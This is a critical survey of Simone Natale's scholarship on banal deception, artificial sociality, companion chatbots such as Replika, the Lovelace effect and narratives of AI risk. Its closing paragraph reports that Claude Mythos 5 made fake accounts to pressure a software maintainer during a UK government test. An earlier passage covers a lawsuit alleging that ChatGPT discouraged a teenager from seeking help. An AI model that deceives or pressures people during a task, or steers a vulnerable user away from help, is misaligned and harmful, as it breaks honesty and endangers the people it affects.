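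ChatGPT is a harder case for the definition. The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater have called it a "bullshit machine", borrowing Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for the truth. They distinguish this from lying, since the model has no intention to deceive. Natale replies that ChatGPT fits banal deception perfectly, because it produces false statements in the same way as true ones. It does fit the requirement that the deception go unnoticed. But in 2021 Natale wrote that banal deception always has some potential value to the user, and it is hard to see the value of an invented fact. By 2024 he was saying only that it can have value. This correction is sensible, but it makes one of the five characteristics optional.

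Natale is more persuasive about how ChatGPT presents itself. It calls itself "I", a practice designers have debated, and OpenAI gave its spoken version some of the imperfections of human speech. Following the computer scientist Toby Walsh, he also treats the word-by-word appearance of answers as a humanising touch. This example is weaker, because the model produces its text that way, and showing it immediately saves the user a wait.

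Natale argues that a banal deception may do more harm in the end than an open fraud, because power often works through things that people dismiss as unimportant. The word "banal" is therefore not meant as an excuse, though it can sound like one. The "like" button gives people a small pleasure and makes it harder for them to leave the platform. A female voice makes an assistant feel familiar and may reinforce the idea that women are there to assist. He judges such cases by their consequences. An owner's affection for a home robot is fairly harmless in itself, but it becomes harmful if the manufacturer uses it to influence how the owner votes.

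This is a reasonable standard, but it means that the concept alone is not enough to reach a verdict. That requires finding out what the consequences are, which Natale, as a historian, mostly leaves to others.

### Reviews

*Deceitful Media* is widely read for an academic book. It has been translated into Italian, Chinese and Portuguese, and by December 2025 the citation database Scopus listed 172 citations of it. Reviewers have mostly praised its central idea and complained about what it leaves out.

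*The AI of the Beholder* points out that Natale follows a line of research that always aimed to imitate people, while other researchers wanted to find out what intelligence is, including forms that look nothing like human thought. The review calls the habit of equating intelligence with human thinking "no less an illusion" than the ones Natale exposes. It also finds that before the last chapter he says too little about the hardware, energy and labour behind AI, and too much about how users perceive it.

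Narain (2024), in *Book Review* (*Media Industries*), wanted more on current applications and on how different groups use voice assistants, and some guidelines for designers. She also found the history too centred on the West. Frankelis (2025) develops this last point in *Performing Intelligence*. She would accept a book about Western culture, but objects that Natale generalises from it to society as a whole. She cites research by Xiao Ge and colleagues in which Chinese participants tended to see AI as part of their surroundings, while Westerners were more inclined to see it as an extension of themselves.

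The objection matters mainly for the social part of Natale's argument. How readily people attribute a personality to a voice may well vary between cultures, and most of his history takes place in American and British laboratories. The objection doesn't weaken the premise about perception, since people everywhere presumably make mistakes like taking a bush for a deer.

### How others have used the idea

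Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the concept to chatbot users in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*. They surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had received deceptive answers from it. In January and February 2024 they also interviewed 12 of them for about half an hour each. They counted any false, inaccurate or misleading answer as banal deception.

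| Question | Survey result |
|---|---|
| Most common kinds of deceptive answer | Oversimplified (54%), outdated (42%) |
| What people did afterwards | Kept using ChatGPT (54%), used it less (39%), stopped (7%) |
| Who is responsible | Designers or creators (50%), ChatGPT itself (21%), users (10%) |

These figures describe an early period of chatbot use, when 61% of the sample used ChatGPT only once a week. The survey also admitted only people who had noticed deception, while Natale's banal deception usually goes unnoticed. Newer data wouldn't fix this problem, because the survey measures how people react to errors they have caught and can't show how many they missed. In the version they published in October 2025, Zhan and colleagues are more careful and ask about "perceived" deceptive behaviour.

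The interviews are closer to Natale's subject. A solicitor who checked almost every answer said that on unfamiliar topics he would take what ChatGPT told him "as the truth". A marketing manager asked for leading thinkers in her industry and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones. Most interviewees decided whether to check an answer by how much was at stake. That is sensible, but it doesn't help much when the false part looks just like the rest.

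Natale supports the rule that people should be told when they are talking to a machine, but he doubts it will solve the problem. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how ELIZA worked, and that didn't put her off. Natale told Cyborg Goddess that regulation, ethical debate among designers and better-informed users would all be needed, and that he hadn't resolved his own ambivalence about deception that is both useful and risky.

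In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, a position paper from May 2026, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig start from research on "dark patterns", interface tricks that lead people into choices they didn't intend, such as sharing more data than they wanted to. A regulator can often spot a dark pattern in a screenshot, but a chatbot may mislead someone over months of agreeable conversation in which no single message looks wrong. Narwane and her colleagues therefore propose adding a little friction to chatbots to protect users, giving people tools to intervene, and auditing long series of conversations for signs of growing dependence.

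Their main example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and discouraged him from seeking help. Narwane and colleagues see this as a banal harm because the chatbot's makers designed it to be agreeable and engaging, with no visible trick. They also adopt Natale's point that users participate in their own deception, and hope that people who recognise their part can withdraw from it. They admit that this may sound harsh. The argument is least convincing in the Raine case because, as they acknowledge, children are less able to protect themselves in this way.

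They also cite the survey by Zhan and colleagues as evidence that language models exploit people's tendency to assume what they hear is true. The survey didn't test this. Zhan and colleagues took the idea from truth-default theory, which Natale criticises in his *Convergence* article for treating deception as an exception to normal communication.

The case for friction doesn't depend on that survey, but any obstacle would inconvenience everyone in order to protect some, because the ease that lets a chatbot mislead people also makes it useful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the obstacle. A reminder after two hours of conversation would bother few people, while people would soon stop noticing a warning on every answer. Narwane and colleagues don't propose a specific measure or report a trial of one.

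## Artificial sociality, AI cultures and his views on AI risk

Since *Deceitful Media*, Natale has written mostly with co-authors, and Iliana Depounti has worked with him most closely on chatbots. In *Artificial Sociality*, Natale and Depounti (2024) define their subject as communicative AI that creates the impression of social behaviour. This covers companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use as a friend or partner, as well as voice assistants, virtual influencers and ChatGPT. They include ChatGPT because even a neutral, informative answer follows social conventions about how an authority should sound.

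Other researchers had used the term "artificial sociality" for computer models of human social behaviour or for new kinds of social life that robots might create. Natale and Depounti argue that the machine produces only the appearance of sociality. They also distinguish artificial sociality from anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human features to things. A robot can look human without being sociable, and some people may enjoy talking to ChatGPT because it isn't a person.

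### Modelling, deception and control

To make a machine seem sociable, its makers need to know how people behave with each other. Early chatbot programmers supplied this knowledge by hand, usually giving the program a role that users would recognise, such as ELIZA's therapist. Neural networks now extract it from huge amounts of data about users, and even computer scientists struggle to tell what the networks have learned. Messaging apps prepared people for chatbots by getting them used to typed conversation.

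Natale and Depounti worry that companies can come to own this knowledge, and that the machines will give people a simplified version of social life. They base the second worry on Bakardjieva's 2015 study of automated social media accounts. Those accounts were much cruder than today's language models, so it isn't clear that her conclusion applies to them.

Natale and Depounti begin their discussion of deception with two famous incidents. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for him. Natale and Depounti think deception is the normal condition of communicative AI and that these were only its most visible cases. Developers can model only the parts of social life they can observe, so the machine reproduces social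 behaviour without the empathy and is therefore social "only in the eye of the beholder".

Learning from behaviour doesn't by itself show that a machine feels nothing, because people also learn about each other's feelings by observing behaviour. Most readers will still agree with the argument's conclusion, at least for Replika.

Control is the most original of the three issues. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a machine can be highly automatic and still leave its user in charge, as an elevator or a camera does. Natale and Depounti doubt that this works for an artificial friend. Siri responds only when called, but Replika sends unprompted encouragement to seem spontaneous. It also changes the subject in odd ways. The sociologist Elena Esposito calls this "virtual contingency", meaning that designers program a machine to be unpredictable within limits. Users like it because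 it makes the avatar seem to have a personality, and giving them complete control would spoil the effect.

Natale and Depounti leave open whether the two can be reconciled. Part of the difficulty disappears if users control the settings rather than each message. Someone who plays music on shuffle gives up choosing the next song but can turn shuffle off. Users would have the same kind of control over a companion if they could turn off unprompted messages, although a lonely user may never want to.

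### Replika girlfriends

An earlier study shows how users saw this conflict. In *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022) analysed a Reddit forum of about 30,000 members, where mostly male users discussed Replika as a girlfriend. Most contributors paid for an account that unlocked romance and erotic role play. The researchers coded the top posts from nine weeks and one further month between January and May 2021 for recurring themes. There were 110 posts, with an average of 25 comments each. To protect users' privacy, they wrote composite accounts instead of quoting anyone.

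The users wanted a girlfriend they could shape who also had a mind of her own. They loved sarcasm and jokes, and were impressed when a bot used slang they hadn't taught it. They hated canned replies, especially when they confided something personal and got a therapy exercise back. Replika's maker, Luka, sold personality traits such as "sassy" and "shy", but users felt buying one defeated the purpose, because a personality was supposed to develop through "training". When an update made the bots dull and repetitive, users called it the "Post-Update Blues".

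They similarly wanted her, as a woman, to be both sexually confident and nurturing, and to like video games apparently by her own choice, like the "cool girl" in Gillian Flynn's novel *Gone Girl*. At the same time, users joked that the bots were manipulating them with sex. Depounti and colleagues conclude that the men were repeating old fantasies about mastering women and machines while believing they had created something new. Luka encouraged this belief by talking about "training", which in computer science means adjusting a neural network on a large body of data. Replika's users could personalise the bot only to a limited degree and had little or no access to its underlying workings.

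The study has much the same weakness as Natale's work on spiritualist magazines. The most popular posts on a male forum are those that entertain its members, so they probably exaggerate how much users swagger. The interpretation is also harsher than the evidence warrants. Many users wrote that they were depressed and isolated and needed tenderness more than sex, and earlier research had found that talking to Replika made some people feel better. Depounti and Saukko later wrote a conference paper about women's romances with the same chatbot, *‘You cannot expect such validation in real life’* (2024).

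The complaints about memory and scripts are dated, since the Replika of 2021 was far less capable than current chatbots. But the wish for a partner who is both obedient and independent doesn't depend on the software, and better software may make such a partner easier to sell.

### The 2025 special issue

In October 2025 the journal *New Media & Society* published a special issue on artificial sociality. In their introduction, *Decoding Artificial Sociality*, Depounti and Natale (2025) argue that digital platforms are making artificial sociality technologies a normal part of their services. ECREA's *Decoding Artificial Sociality* (2025) summarises the seven articles that follow.

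The issue's main addition is an account of the work users do. Jieun Lee shows how the Korean company ScatterLab built its chatbot Luda from users' own conversations, and how even abusive messages could become useful business data. In their study of Replika users, Shuyi Pan, Leopoldina Fortunati and Autumn Edwards treat the hours users spend training their bots as a kind of unpaid labour. This gives a different view of the men on Reddit, whose creativity Depounti and colleagues had called rather illusory. Even if their control was an illusion, the company benefited from their effort.

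Gina Neff and Peter Nagy describe how people have to fit a companion into their lives again each time it changes, a more general version of the Post-Update Blues. Ilir Rama and Massimo Airoldi study class and find that language models reproduce social patterns of taste. Saul Albert and his co-authors propose a "Conversational Action Test" to measure how well artificial agents manage a conversation. This is slightly at odds with the idea that sociality exists only in the user's perception, because a machine's performance on the test presumably doesn't depend on what its users feel.

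### The Lovelace effect

Natale had already made a similar argument about creativity, with the digital media scholar Leah Henrickson. In his 1950 paper on the Turing Test, Turing discussed what people now call the Lovelace objection, that a computer can't originate anything and only does what its programmers tell it to. He took it from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson (2022) point out that just before making this point, Lovelace warned that people tend first to overrate something new and remarkable and then to undervalue it. She was thinking about how people respond to the machine as well as what it can do. Natale and Henrickson therefore use "Lovelace effect" for situations in which users perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative.

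Their example is AICAN, an image generator by the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal. He trained it on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art and designed it to learn their style without copying it too closely. In 2019 a gallery in Chelsea, the centre of New York's art world, gave AICAN a solo exhibition. The gallery hung the pictures separately, put several in wooden frames, and used titles such as "Faceless Portrait of a Merchant". The publicity presented Elgammal and AICAN as collaborators, and prints sold for between $6,000 and $18,000. Elgammal noted that people at technology venues had been slower to accept the pictures as art.

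Natale and Henrickson conclude that the setting mattered at least as much as the software. They show convincingly that the gallery did everything it could to make the pictures look like art. But they didn't interview visitors, and one fact they report counts against their conclusion. Elgammal's team had shown AICAN's pictures and human works to people at an art fair, and viewers often couldn't tell which were which. The test wasn't neutral, because the team chose the human works. Still, both groups of pictures were shown in the same setting, so the setting can't explain why people confused them.

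In an article for The Conversation, Henrickson and Natale go further and write that "no computer is objectively creative". This is harder to defend. They had earlier noted that when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a person sat opposite Lee and placed its stones, which made it look more like a human opponent. The person's presence doesn't explain why Lee lost, though it may help to explain the public's excitement.

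### AI in the plural

Reviewers had complained that *Deceitful Media* was too centred on the West, and some of Natale's recent work addresses this. In *Global AI cultures*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025) and eleven other scholars object that people discuss generative AI as if it were the same everywhere, which makes one technical culture, mostly Western, look like the neutral standard. Writers who do mention other cultures often rely on stereotypes, such as the idea that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots, although people in many countries form attachments to machines.

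Language is their clearest example. Companies train most language models largely on English text, so the models tend to work better in English. Copyright and privacy laws have a similar but less obvious effect. They determine what data a company may use, which influences how well its models perform. Countries with looser rules may therefore gain an advantage. Many countries in the Global South have little say in any of this, and large technology companies have refused regulatory requests from African governments.

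Natale and colleagues ask developers to collect more varied data, citing Karya, an Indian initiative that gathers data in languages with few digital resources. They also want developers to learn how narrow datasets affect the people they leave out, respect communities that refuse, including indigenous groups in Latin America and the Pacific, and ensure fair conditions for data workers. They ask policymakers to let more countries shape the rules, through cooperation between countries in the Global South and through global agreements. As examples to follow, they give the Internet Governance Forum and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which Natale has advised.

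They promise that this would make AI more efficient as well as fairer. That is plausible for language, since a model that handles Swahili badly is less useful in Kenya, but they give no measurements. Their aims can also conflict. A community that withholds its data may protect its rights but end up with a model that serves it worse. The article doesn't discuss how to choose between the two.

Arora and Natale (2025) wrote *Situating AI* for their own field, as the introduction to a themed section of *Media, Culture & Society*. They argue that debates on AI ethics focus too much on metaphysical questions, such as how humans differ from machines, and miss how people in particular places live with the technology.

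### Superintelligence and present systems

Natale has long criticized the focus on future AI risks. In *Deceitful Media*, he wrote that a "contemporary obsession with apocalyptic and futuristic visions" of AI, including superintelligence, makes people less aware of what existing systems are doing to them. His examples of present effects are often small. In the 2021 essay *Artificial intelligence and gullible humans*, he introduced his argument about AI by asking whether the Twitter account of NASA's Perseverance rover, which posted from Mars in the first person, was deceptive.

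He developed the view with Paolo Bory, of the Polytechnic University of Milan, and Christian Katzenbach. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished strong AI, which would have a mind, from weak AI. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) applies the distinction to stories. Strong narratives give AI human or superhuman faculties, while weak ones deal with existing systems and what they do. Both kinds can be fictional or about real systems. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is a weak narrative because it is about a voice assistant and surveillance, while Lemoine told a strong one about a real program, LaMDA. He described it as a child who happened to know physics, which suggested that strong AI already existed and only had to mature.

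Bory and colleagues criticise the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They accept that nobody can rule out the dangers it described, but object that such warnings draw attention away from discrimination, fake images and the copyright claims of artists. They are harsher on longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, which they call "dangerous" because it could divert money and attention from people who need help now.

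Their own survey of policy gives mixed support for this. Officials do introduce the subject in grand language. A draft report for the European Parliament suggested that AI could be thought of as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But the EU's AI Act, which came out of those debates, deals with specific uses in areas such as education, biometrics and border control. If talk of superintelligence had crowded out attention to present harms, the law should look different. Bory and colleagues describe the contrast well, but they still warn that strong narratives could derail policymaking and don't show a case where this happened.

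The category of strong narratives is also too broad. It combines the belief that a chatbot has feelings with the fear that people could lose control of a very capable system. That fear doesn't depend on the belief, since a machine could do great damage without being conscious or resembling a person.

### Companion chatbots and disclosure

Natale's recent public comments are mostly about companion chatbots and similar systems. "These systems don't feel, but they are designed to make us feel," he said in a November 2025 Loughborough University press release, *The ‘illusion’ of social AI*. He added that this has serious social, economic and ethical consequences. He and Depounti called for rigorous ethical guidelines in their 2024 article but didn't write any.

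He doesn't seem to have commented publicly in 2025 or 2026 on the new AI disclosure laws. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's AI Act requires systems that interact with people to tell them they are dealing with AI from August 2026, unless this is obvious. California has a similar rule, with stricter requirements for minors. Tech Policy Press argues that the exception for obvious cases may exempt companion chatbots, because their users usually know they are talking to AI.

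This fits Natale's earlier doubts about whether disclosure is enough. His work on control suggests that limiting unprompted messages might do more, although this is an inference and he hasn't proposed it.

### What has changed since 2021

In *Deceitful Media*, Natale wrote that nobody had yet created a program able to pass the Turing Test. That is no longer true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time.

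The result makes one sentence of the book out of date but supports its main argument. The same model passed or failed depending on the character it played, as Natale would expect if the test measures the judges' impressions.

Mathematics is a harder case for Natale's view. AI systems now solve open mathematical problems, and a computer can check some of their proofs. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on expectations about art or authority, so a Lovelace effect can't explain it. People still decide which theorems are interesting, and the effect still describes well how they come to call a machine creative. But the claim that creativity exists only in their perception looks much weaker. Bory and colleagues' statement that all existing AI is limited to narrow domains also looks much weaker, since one general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

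Natale could reply that he studies how users perceive machines, and that nothing a machine proves can refute an account of perception. He doesn't appear to have made this reply, but it follows from how he and Henrickson frame their article. It would hold for his concept of banal deception and most of what he says about artificial sociality, but not for his claims about the machines themselves.

Banal deception also does not cover a model that acts dishonestly. In a British government test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). People who worry about superintelligence had long warned of such behaviour, and their concerns are harder to treat as a distraction from the present now that an existing system has behaved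 this way.
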